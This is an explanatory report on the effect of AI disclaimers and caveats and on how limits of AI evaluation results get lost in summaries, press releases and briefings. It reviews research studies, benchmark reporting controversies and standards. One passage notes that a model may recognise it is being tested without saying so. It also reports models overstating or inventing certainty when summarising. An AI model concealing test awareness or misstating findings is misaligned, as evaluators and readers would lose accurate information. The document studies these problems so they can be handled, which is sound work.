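Warnings would be more useful if they appeared on the answers most likely to be wrong. A model's internal confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer, gives some indication of which answers those are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this with the confidence of people who read the model's explanations. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time.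 People's confidence was higher for the right one about 59–60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, 179 participants were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in answers that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but they did not answer more questions correctly themselves. Most knew little about the subjects. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

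Whether people have another source to consult explains a good deal about when warnings work. Kim's participants could look things up, so doubting the AI led some of them to a better source, while Steyvers's participants had only their own guess. A warning to claimants therefore needs to tell them where else to get an answer, as the ministry's notice does by sending them to an adviser.

The models used in these experiments are now old, and later ones may be better at detecting their own errors. But *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the published figures for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85, on the same scale where Steyvers's models scored 0.75 to 0.78. It also gives an example in which a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones.

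### Warnings about where a system fails

An evaluator who knows which topics an AI system handles poorly can warn about those instead of giving a general warning. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people deal with AI errors and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while more specific warnings looked promising. In experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), people who read descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail became better at catching its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task.

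The review also describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which telling people that AI is an unreliable source made them trust AI less, but particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them about as much as before. A general warning can lower people's trust in AI without making them doubt the specific answer they are reading.

The case for specific warnings is less certain than it sounds. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared a risky topic with a safer one in the same experiment. So researchers don't know whether a warning about joint tenancies would make people check that topic more carefully or check everything a little more. A specific warning also depends on the evaluator being right about where the errors are.

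For the ministry, a specific warning is fairly clearly better than a general one, and it costs no more to print. An adviser who reads "Check every answer about joint tenancies" knows which answers to doubt and what to do about them. If the evaluator doesn't know where the errors are, a general reminder to verify answers may be worth including, especially if errors could have serious consequences. The LSAT result is a weak reason to expect some benefit from it.

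Making answers easier to check may do more than either warning. In a later experiment that the review describes, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that people may trust an answer with a citation even when the citation barely supports it.

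People also check less than they say. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw AI answers said they relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about a third. Some may have counted reading a source's title as reading the source. To find out whether its notice works, the ministry should look at the assistant's click log rather than a satisfaction survey.

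### What people learn from using the system

A weak disclaimer would matter less if users soon found out for themselves how reliable a system is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser that tried to persuade them of a particular answer. In the first two experiments, some participants had an AI adviser that argued for the right answer in every opening conversation, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer.

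When people found out the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned whether to trust the AI. A reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, an AI that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right 38%. People relied on the AI heavily from the start and stopped only when they had evidence that it was wrong.

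The questions were hard enough that most people couldn't spot a bad argument unaided, so someone with more knowledge might learn without feedback. A claimant asking about housing benefit is probably more like the participants. If the assistant wrongly says that a joint tenant can't claim, the claimant may not apply, and so never get feedback that the answer was wrong.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that people used an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors, but whether those errors came on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. They seem to have learned how often the tool failed more readily than which tasks it failed on. If that holds more widely, a warning about which tasks a tool fails on gives users the information they are least likely to learn on their own.

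Jones and colleagues did not test warnings, so their experiments can't show whether a disclaimer would have protected people from the unreliable AI. But the results suggest that the ministry could make better use of its effort by showing its advisers a few of the assistant's answers each month, beside the correct ones from the regulations.

### When people stop noticing

The most common objection to standing disclaimers is habituation, which means that people respond less and less to a signal they keep seeing. The objection is plausible. If the ministry puts a warning on all of the assistant's answers, 78 of every 100 warnings will appear beside a correct answer, and advisers who check will mostly find no error.

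Bo and colleagues raise this problem about their own disclaimer. They expect it to work best on new users or in short sessions. They suggest showing a warning only where errors are especially common, or working it into the conversation so that it is less predictable.

The direct evidence on whether the effect of a warning wears off is weak. Participants in one experiment saw advice on just four questions, and medical students in another saw three cases, too few to show an effect wearing off. Todkar reports signs of "banner blindness", meaning that people overlook a notice at the top of a page because they see so many. But for texts about AI, this rests on an average influence rating of 3.11 for a disclaimer at the top, compared with 3.12 for no disclaimer.

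An experiment on habituation would have to follow the same people for weeks. Until somebody runs one, evaluators can treat the possibility of habituation as a good reason to cut warnings that nobody needs, but it is a weak reason to cut one that would change a decision. Evaluation reports carry a slightly different risk, which is that an official who has read in five reports that the tests "have limitations" will probably skip that sentence in the sixth, even if the limitation there is serious.

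### What readers make of the answers without a warning

If some answers carry a warning, people may conclude that somebody has checked the rest. Misinformation researchers call this the implied-truth effect. It is the main argument against attaching warnings to specific answers, and that argument is stronger when the warnings miss many errors.

Suppose the assistant gets 22 of every 100 answers wrong and flags the answers it is least sure of. It flags 13 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones, which would be fairly typical given the published figures on model confidence. Of the 71 answers without a flag, nine are still wrong, or about one in eight. A claimant who assumes that unflagged answers are correct will be misled by all nine.

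The experiment by Kim and colleagues allows a rough check of whether doubt on some answers makes the others look verified, although they did not design it for this. If it had that effect, people who saw doubt on some answers should have accepted more of the wrong answers that carried none, but they did not. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the impersonal group answered correctly 32.8% of the time, almost the same as the 33.0% in the group that never saw any doubt. The first-person group did better, at 43.6%, perhaps because the doubt made them more careful with every answer.

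This result is encouraging, but it comes from an exploratory comparison of four wrong answers, in an experiment where half the answers expressed doubt. People might read more into the absence of a warning if warnings were rare, or if a ministry had told them that the assistant flags its own mistakes.

If a limitation statement lists three problems, a minister may assume that the evaluator looked for others and found none. The "Not tested" label protects against this by stopping readers from taking silence about Welsh as a sign that the assistant works in Welsh. The ministry can similarly add to the specific warning on its website: "Other answers can be wrong too. In our test, about one in five was wrong."

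### What a warning does to whoever gives it

A disclosure can also affect the person who makes it. Someone who has admitted to a conflict of interest may feel free to give more slanted advice, since the listener has been told. An evaluator who has written "we did not test claimants' questions" may feel that the disclosure is enough and never test them. Psychologists call this moral licensing. None of the AI experiments described here measured this effect, because they studied only people who read warnings.

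The argument applies most clearly to companies that both warn about an AI system and sell it. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation may post a disclaimer to make users sceptical while marketing the system to them as reliable. One of Kim's participants already suspected a motive, and thought that the AI expressed doubt "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong".

The law limits how far a disclosure can shift responsibility to the user. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, and lost even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. One tribunal's decision doesn't set a rule for evaluators, but the same reasoning could be used against an evaluator who puts a reassuring score on the first page and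 the caveat in an annex.

It is still better to disclose a constraint, as METR did when it noted that OpenAI had to approve its post, than to conceal it, but it is a mistake to treat disclosure as a substitute for independence. An evaluator can make that mistake less likely by also saying what will happen next and when, for instance "We will test 100 claimants' questions before the launch in March."

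### From AI answers to test reports

The participants in these experiments were students, online workers and members of the public, judging single answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. None of the experiments tested what officials do with an evaluation report. A buyer makes one large decision and may not find out for a year whether it was a good one. Jones's results suggest that people in that position learn very little from experience.

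Appropriate reliance is also harder to define for a test result. A diagnosis is right or wrong, but a score of 83% can be good evidence for one decision, such as whether to continue a trial with staff, and bad evidence for another, such as whether to let the public use the system unsupervised. A caveat works if it changes the second decision without affecting the first. If it makes the minister distrust the whole report, it has the same fault as the general warning in the invented table.

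Several findings may not apply to evaluation reports at all. The phrase "I'm not sure, but..." changed what people did when it came from a search engine, but it might only look weak in a government institute's report. Longer explanations from an AI made people unjustifiably more confident. A long account of methods could likewise make readers too confident in a score, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it does.

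The difference between Kim's participants and Steyvers's probably applies to officials too, because it depends on whether people have a better source to turn to. An official who reads that a score is unreliable but has no other evidence will most likely use the score anyway. A caveat such as "We did not test questions written by claimants" is therefore more useful when followed by "Before you sign, ask the supplier to run 100 of them."

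## How caveats are lost between the report and the decision

Officials can act on a caveat only if it reaches them. Most decision-makers learn about a test result from a summary, briefing or headline, whose writer had to shorten someone else's text. The table shows how the ministry's test result is reported in each document of an invented chain.

| Document | Wording | Left out at this step |
|---|---|---|
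| Technical report | "The grader marked 83 of 100 answers correct (95% interval 74% to 89%), but passed five wrong ones. Ministry staff wrote the questions. We did not test claimants' own." | |
| Report summary | "The assistant scored 83% (74% to 89%) on questions written by ministry staff." | The grader's errors and the untested questions |
| Press notice | "The assistant answers 83% of housing-benefit questions correctly." | The range and who wrote the questions |
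| Minister's briefing | "The assistant is over 80% accurate." | The subject of the questions |

Each writer made a reasonable cut to the sentence they were given. But the ministry requires 80% accuracy, and the assistant actually answered 78 of the 100 questions correctly. The evaluator had already left out the caveat that puts it below the standard in the first summary, before any press officer saw the result.

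### METR's chart in the news

METR publishes long explanations with its chart of time horizons, which measure the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a news story on a British radio station's website, reported METR's finding as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The seven months is right, since Kwa gives the long-run trend as one doubling every six or seven months. But the doubling was in the length of the tasks, and Kwa had explained in METR's January note that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. The story mentions software development two sentences earlier, but readers won't see that context if someone quotes only the "twice as good" sentence.

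In February 2026 MIT Technology Review published Grace Huckins's article *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*. Kwa told her that he expects publicity to strip out the caveats whatever METR does. A summary of the article by AInauten News, a site that condenses other outlets' stories, lends his view some support, because it wrongly described METR's graph as a bar chart of "autonomous replication and hacking tasks". The columnist Derek Thompson also set out to correct several major misunderstandings of the chart, but only paying subscribers can read his full analysis, while anyone can see the chart.

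The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists cited METR's chart as evidence that human-level AI is close, worriers cited it as evidence of catastrophe, and chief executives changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The article points out that METR measures none of this. The chart was probably not the executives' only reason, so it is hard to know how much the missing caveats mattered.

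Kwa's prediction is too pessimistic as a general rule, because some writers do keep caveats. The Star kept the caveat that METR's tasks are limited to programming and AI research, and METR (2026) called Huckins's article "particularly nuanced" in a progress report.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI model can work out unfamiliar games without instructions. In September 2026 its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The scores differed because of the harness, the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it remembers between moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with a standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and requires it to keep its own notes. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden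 reasoning and condensing long conversations.

ARC Prize explained that the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, so the choice between harness and adapter mattered more than the reasoning setting. ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming" that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

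OpenAI opened its launch post with the 99.9% score but didn't name the harness behind it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits that it published this comparison too. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with the new model's 62.7% on that harness, which is still an eightfold rise. The mistake was avoidable, since OpenAI had published a post in July, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about what the same two features did for Sol.

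Even ARC Prize did not mention the harness in the summary at the top of its post, which reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Only the body of the post explains that this figure comes from the adapter harness. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt then gave the 96% figure in OpenAI's launch post, again without mentioning the harness.

The Japanese version of the launch post also misstates who did the testing. In English, Kamradt calls Astra "the best model we've ever tested", where "we" means ARC Prize. The Japanese text replaces "we" with "OpenAI", which turns an outside tester's verdict into a developer's opinion of its own product. It also credits OpenAI with the human baseline, which ARC Prize established by testing about 500 members of the public.

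A figure can also change after somebody copies it. TNW reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI altered five figures in the post after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, so an official who copied it while it was 2% would have given a minister less than half the final figure.

Other writers reported both scores together. Buntz (2026) put the limit in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Simon Willison led with 99.9% on his blog but mentioned the adapter and the 62.7% in the same sentence. ARC Prize may have made this easy, because the first sentence of its summary gives both scores and both harnesses. The 96% came with no such sentence. Nobody has counted how many outlets used which version, so this is only a plausible explanation.

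### What press releases pass on

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 health press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and 668 resulting news stories. A third of the releases on correlational research made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When a release did this, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. Exaggeration seems to have brought little extra coverage, since 57% of the exaggerated releases and 50% of the others got any, a difference that could be due to chance.

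Caveats also tend to reach news stories through press releases. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), 46% of stories included a caveat about a causal claim if the press release had one, compared with 10% if it did not. If anything, releases with such caveats got more coverage.

These are correlations, and careful press officers may differ in other ways. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices, 312 press releases and 2,257 news stories. For some releases, they suggested matching the wording of the main claim to the evidence, for example by reporting a correlation as "drinking wine may increase cancer risk". For others, they suggested adding a separate statement, such as a warning that the study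 could not show that wine caused the cancers. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant synonym change.

The randomised comparison found little difference between the groups. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories where the researchers had suggested better wording and 52% where they had not. Separate statements appeared in 15% and 10% of stories respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. But press offices rejected many of the suggestions, and many drafts in the control group were already cautious, so the two groups' releases were fairly similar.

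Adams and colleagues also compared stories by what the press releases finally contained. A separate statement of the caveat appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in fewer than 1% when it did not. This comparison is no longer randomised, but it is hard to explain such a low figure unless journalists almost never add this caveat themselves. If the evaluator's announcement leaves the caveat out, news stories very probably will too.

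Including a caveat did not detectably reduce news coverage. In the randomised comparison, 53% of press releases in the groups with suggested statements made the news, against 56% in the others. The confidence interval includes a fall from 56% to about 50%, so a small reduction is possible.

Nobody has run this trial on AI test results. AI developers' launch posts are also advertisements, so their writers have a stronger motive to omit limitations than a university press officer has. Still, most omissions can probably be explained without a bad motive. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* suggests that most exaggeration comes from trying to be clear and interesting.

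### When a language model writes the summary

A busy official may ask an AI model to condense the report. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a claim: omitting which group was studied, moving from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. The ministry's press notice contains the second change, with "answers" in place of "scored".

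One trial reported that a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. The model Llama 3.3 described the drug in its summary as "an effective and safe treatment option". Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in summaries by human experts.

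Overall, telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a reason for the general pattern: models rate broad scientific claims more highly than lay readers do.

The problem persists in a newer test. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. When asked to write in the style of The New York Times, the models changed how certain a scientific finding sounded in 44% to 75% of cases. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. A Claude model was near the top of that range, so an evaluator should not count on one company's models to preserve caveats. Another AI model judged the certainty, and human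 judges often disagreed with one another, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Results often pass through several documents, and each rewrite can make them sound more certain. On the radiology sentences, the same Claude model had raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and 40% after five. On scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. Instructions to preserve certainty helped but did not fully prevent the change.

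Caveats can also be added when a text is revised. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.3 qualifications per 100 words that the text it was given did not support, compared with 0.04 in the original paragraphs. When asked only to polish, it added almost none. Two doctoral students checked the rewrites against the full papers and found most of the added qualifications redundant.

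The two results don't conflict, because revising for reviewers is a different task from summarising. How a model handles caveats seems to depend heavily on the instruction. It may delete the evaluator's caveats when asked for a news story, or add caveats the evaluator never wrote when asked to make a briefing withstand criticism. In both cases the minister reads a limitation statement that nobody has checked against the test.

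### Caveats that survive quotation

A detachable caveat sits in another sentence or a footnote, and the claim makes sense without it. A built-in caveat is part of the claim, so anyone who quotes the claim also quotes the limit. The trial by Adams and colleagues tested two suggestions for press releases that come close to this distinction. When the press release worded its headline and main claim to match the evidence, 60% of news headlines also matched it. When the caveat was a separate statement, only 20% of stories included it.

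Comparing 60% with 20% overstates the advantage of building the limit into the wording, because 32% of news headlines matched the evidence even when the press release did not. The difference is 28 percentage points for careful wording and about 20 for a separate statement, which still favours building the limit in.

In the trial, the caution built into a claim was often only the word "may", which is easy to delete and doesn't explain why the claim might be wrong. METR built a limit into the name "50% time horizon", yet even Kwa usually shortens it to "time horizon". People are more likely to keep a limit if deleting it would make the sentence meaningless or plainly change its claim.

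Take METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A hurried reader turns this into "Claude Opus 4.5 can do five-hour tasks". The evaluator could write instead:

> Claude Opus 4.5 fails about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

If a report says a model "fails about half" of software tasks, nobody can cut that phrase and still have a sentence. "Completes about half" is equally true, but it is easily shortened to "completes". It may still be the better wording for a security official, since an attacker might be content to succeed half the time. With either wording, somebody may drop the word "software", or the separate sentence needed to give the interval of roughly 2 to 20 hours. A sentence has room for only one or two limits, so the evaluator should include whichever would change the decision.

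The obvious objection to the rewritten sentence is that it has 17 words and the misreading has seven. Headline writers may ignore it and write their own without any caveat. The health trial doesn't settle whether they would, because its rewording often added only a word or two. An evaluator who wants public attention could reasonably choose a shorter sentence and accept some misreading, because METR's chart has probably done more to alert people to fast progress than a more careful chart would have.

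The objection is much weaker for a minister's briefing, because it doesn't have to compete for readers. "The assistant correctly answered 78 of 100 questions written by our own staff" fits on one line, and the minister can see that 78 is below 80.

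## What existing standards require evaluators to say

Hardly any AI rule would have stopped the ministry's evaluator from omitting the grader's five errors from the report summary. Several documents now call for evaluators to state limitations, but few are binding, and evaluators still choose most of the wording.

The binding duties come from the European Union's AI Act. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. NIST has drafted two sets of voluntary guidance. AI 800-2 covers automated tests and how to report them. AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers public documents about models and datasets. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), is also voluntary.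 Reuel and colleagues have proposed Evaluation Cards, a voluntary tool that summarises benchmarks in plain language.

| Document | Status | Must evaluators state limitations? | Is the wording fixed? | Does it consider non-expert readers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Binding, from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes | No | Yes, if they work for the organisation using the system |
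| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes | No | Hardly, since the main reader is a regulator |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | It asks for "qualified claims" | Apparently not | Hardly |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Voluntary draft | Recommended in some cases | No | Yes |
| NAAIMES guide | Voluntary | It asks for exclusions and uncertainty | No | No |
| Evaluation Cards | Proposal | Yes, under "Main caveat" | Only the headings | Yes |

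### Duties in EU law

Article 13 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes systems public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply instructions to the organisations that use it. The instructions must include the accuracy users can expect, the metric used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also include the system's performance for particular groups of people.

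If the ministry were in an EU country and bought its assistant to decide claims, Article 13 of the EU AI Act would apply. The supplier could foresee that claimants leave out facts, so its instructions would have to mention this if it could lower accuracy. The instructions must also be correct, complete and clear, so the supplier would find it hard to print 83% once staff had found that the right figure was 78%. But an assistant that only explains the rules to claimants is probably not high-risk, so Article 13 would probably not apply to it, even though a wrong answer could harm a claimant just as much.

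These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as benefits, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the amendment moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

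Article 13 binds providers, so it would not apply to an outside evaluator such as METR or UK AISI. Either could publish a score with no caveats without violating it.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. For the most capable models, developers must also document their evaluation results for regulators and describe how they looked for limitations.

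NAAIMES notes that, for the most capable models, one of the Code's appendices requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is sound under the conditions of the test, and external validity if it also holds in the real world. Developers that sign the Code send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models. The report must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

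The requirement to state those conditions is probably the most useful in any of these documents, because it ties a limitation to a decision. Suppose the ministry's standard were 70%. The assistant scored 78% after correction, so the evaluator could warn that it would miss the standard if its accuracy on claimants' own questions was more than eight points lower. The AI Office has specialists to read the full report, but officials elsewhere may never see the conditions, because the Code asks developers to publish only a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

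### What the voluntary guidance asks for

NIST released AI 800-2 as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It may still be a draft, since the NAAIMES guide of July 2026 links to the January version. Its ninth and last practice is "Report Qualified Claims". ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that evaluators following the draft should qualify their claims, avoid generalising beyond the scope of the test, and give confidence intervals or standard errors.

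One recent example is DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, the NIST centre behind AI 800-2. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem has 600 chemistry questions on topics with both useful and harmful applications. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly.

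Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much "uplift", or extra ability, a novice could get from a model. But the results in the article cover only the models' answers, not what novices did with them. A qualified claim would be: "The best models answered about 67% of our 600 questions correctly (between 63% and 71%). This does not show how much they would help a beginner." The range assumes one attempt at each question. Hong and colleagues' trial, which did test novices, found no clear benefit from AI on its main outcome. NIST has since drafted separate guidance on measuring uplift and asked for comments on it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

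The NAAIMES guide is more specific about what to disclose. It asks evaluators to acknowledge what their test leaves out, discuss how well the benchmark measures the intended ability, and report uncertainty. It also asks them to record whether the model's safeguards were on or off, because a model that refuses dangerous questions can look less capable than it is. If a model mentions that it may be in a test, evaluators should report this beside the results and discuss how it could affect them. The guide adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a report that "the model showed no awareness of the test" would need to include this caveat.

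The guide also tells evaluators to check an automated grader against human judgement on a representative sample. The ministry's staff did this and found the five errors, but the evaluator could still leave them out of the summary.

### How a document can conform without a limitation

AI 300-1 shows how little a request for limitations may require. In it, Amironesei and Dunietz divide a public document about a model into entries and mark each as required, recommended or optional, sometimes depending on circumstances. In the default version for models, the "Limitations" entry is recommended only if the provider knows that people are likely to try the model for something it is technically unsuited to. "Performance Limitations" is recommended only if testing has revealed limits that users might not notice. Confidence intervals fall under an optional entry.

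A provider can leave out everything that is only recommended and still claim to conform. It must identify the model and describe it briefly, and in some circumstances give details such as licence terms, but it does not have to state any limitations.

Both conditions also depend on what the provider already knows. A provider that tested its model in Welsh and got poor results should report them, but one that never tested it in Welsh has nothing to put in either entry. The guidance on evaluation as a whole partly fills this gap by recommending that providers explain the limitations of their tests. A careful provider would say there that it had not tested the model in Welsh, but it could omit this and still conform.

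The draft covers only models and datasets, but decision-makers usually buy systems. The ministry's assistant is a system, and it may combine a model with a search tool, filters and the ministry's own documents, any of which can cause a wrong answer. Leaving systems to future work is reasonable for a standard, and Amironesei and Dunietz did so because they consider documentation practices for systems less mature.

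Buyers can make the draft stricter because it allows anyone to write a "profile", a version of the template adapted to a particular use, which can make recommended entries compulsory. A ministry could write a profile that requires both entries on limitations and make conformity a condition of its contract. The guidance would remain voluntary for everyone else. For its assistant, the ministry would need to add a separate clause about the complete system.

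The text may still change. NIST took comments until September 2026 and plans to submit a final version to the committees that write international standards through ISO and IEC. It expects to be only one of many contributors to their work.

### Proposals for what to write

None of these documents gives evaluators standard sentences to choose from. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims that a model is the best available, argues that the wording of such claims should match the strength of the evidence. It warns that readers often assume the top model in an overall ranking is broadly better, even when it leads on only some of the tasks. Because researchers share the habits behind such claims, it argues that little is likely to change if individual authors have to act alone. This is a good argument for common wording, since an evaluator who writes more cautiously than competitors may seem to have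 the weaker result.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) comes closest to offering such wording. It proposes a reporting form and explains what to write when an evaluator can't complete part of it:

| What the evaluator cannot do | What to report instead |
|---|---|
| Break down the score | The successes may be concentrated among easy questions |
| Find the point at which a bigger budget stops raising the score | The score is a lower bound |
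| Publish how the questions were made | The test will probably become less reliable, with a date after which scores are not comparable |
| Control for one common kind of contamination | "Not controlled" |

The form accepts "not controlled" as an answer. Like the label "Not tested", this gives evaluators a reason to admit a gap instead of leaving a blank. The form also checks answers against each other. If an evaluator claims to have controlled for contamination but gave the model network access or never reviewed the transcripts, the form flags the claim as an assumption.

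The form's entry on elicitation follows earlier work, including STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025. STREAM asks evaluators to report details such as the instructions given to the model, its tools, how they sampled its answers and the limits on its resources. A specialist can use those details to judge whether weak elicitation made the score too low, but a minister can't, so the evaluator also needs to state the conclusion that "the model can do at least this much."

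In their comment on AI 800-2, researchers at Princeton University supported the practice on qualified claims and suggested additions. They said evaluators should not present a single run as proof that a model is reliable, or assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent. The researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They also want claims to specify whether the system will assist a person or work alone. This matters to the ministry because an adviser may notice an error that a claimant would miss.

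### How far the documents consider non-expert readers

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that the practice on qualified claims focuses on communication among technical people. It says insurers already use evaluation data to price cover for companies that operate AI systems. It asks NIST to suggest formats for readers who may not understand confidence intervals, including summaries that translate statistics into risks. The Box Commons campaigns for independent certification of AI systems, which would create more such readers, but the objection is sound. Requiring a confidence interval helps an official only if someone also explains whether different values in the interval would lead to different decisions.

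In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil rights and civil society groups say they want legal and compliance staff to help decide what a test should measure. This would involve non-technical people well before the report stage. The Alliance had tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race, and its manual checks caught failures that the automated scoring had missed. The groups also ask NIST to recommend what to do when a test shows that a system is harmful or unfit for its purpose. The letter doesn't discuss how to word results, but a recommended action would help an official who understands a caveat without knowing how to act on it.

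NAAIMES excludes the interpretation of results from its guide's scope. That is defensible in a manual for people running tests, since the right interpretation depends on the decision. But the guide is meant to support evaluators whose work businesses and governments will use, and those evaluators still need guidance on how to explain a score. One aim of ISED's post on what evaluators should share is consistent interpretation. The post proposes general principles for developers, government agencies and independent researchers, and ISED describes them as consistent with AI 800-2 and the NAAIMES guide.

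Amironesei and Dunietz pay the most attention to readers. Their draft asks for "factual, technically precise, evidence-based" information and for text that is "as plain and concise as feasible", especially for the public. It warns that long, detailed documents can overwhelm people and suggests writing different versions for different audiences. It also recommends feedback, user testing and designing documents with their readers, but only as far as the organisation's own objectives call for it, so a supplier that wants to sell a model quickly could decide that very little of this is needed.

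According to the draft, writing several versions takes extra work. A caveat can also get lost between versions, as happened on the way to the minister's briefing. A standard could reduce this risk by requiring every version to include any caveat that would change the decision.

Evaluation Cards are built around separate views for researchers and for other readers. These views can only show published information, and most benchmarks have so little documentation that a policy reader may learn little from them, even if the layout is clear.

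### Audit opinions

International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705), which is binding in many countries, prescribes the wording financial auditors must use when they cannot give a company's accounts a clean opinion. The wording depends on whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and on how much of the accounts the problem affects.

| | Serious, but limited to part of the accounts | Serious and widespread |
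|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair "except for" the matter described | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fair |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair "except for" the possible effects | Disclaimer of opinion: the auditor gives no opinion |

Auditors issue a "disclaimer of opinion" only when a specific lack of evidence prevents them from reaching a conclusion, which makes it very different from a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". METR did much the same as these auditors when it declined to treat any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement.

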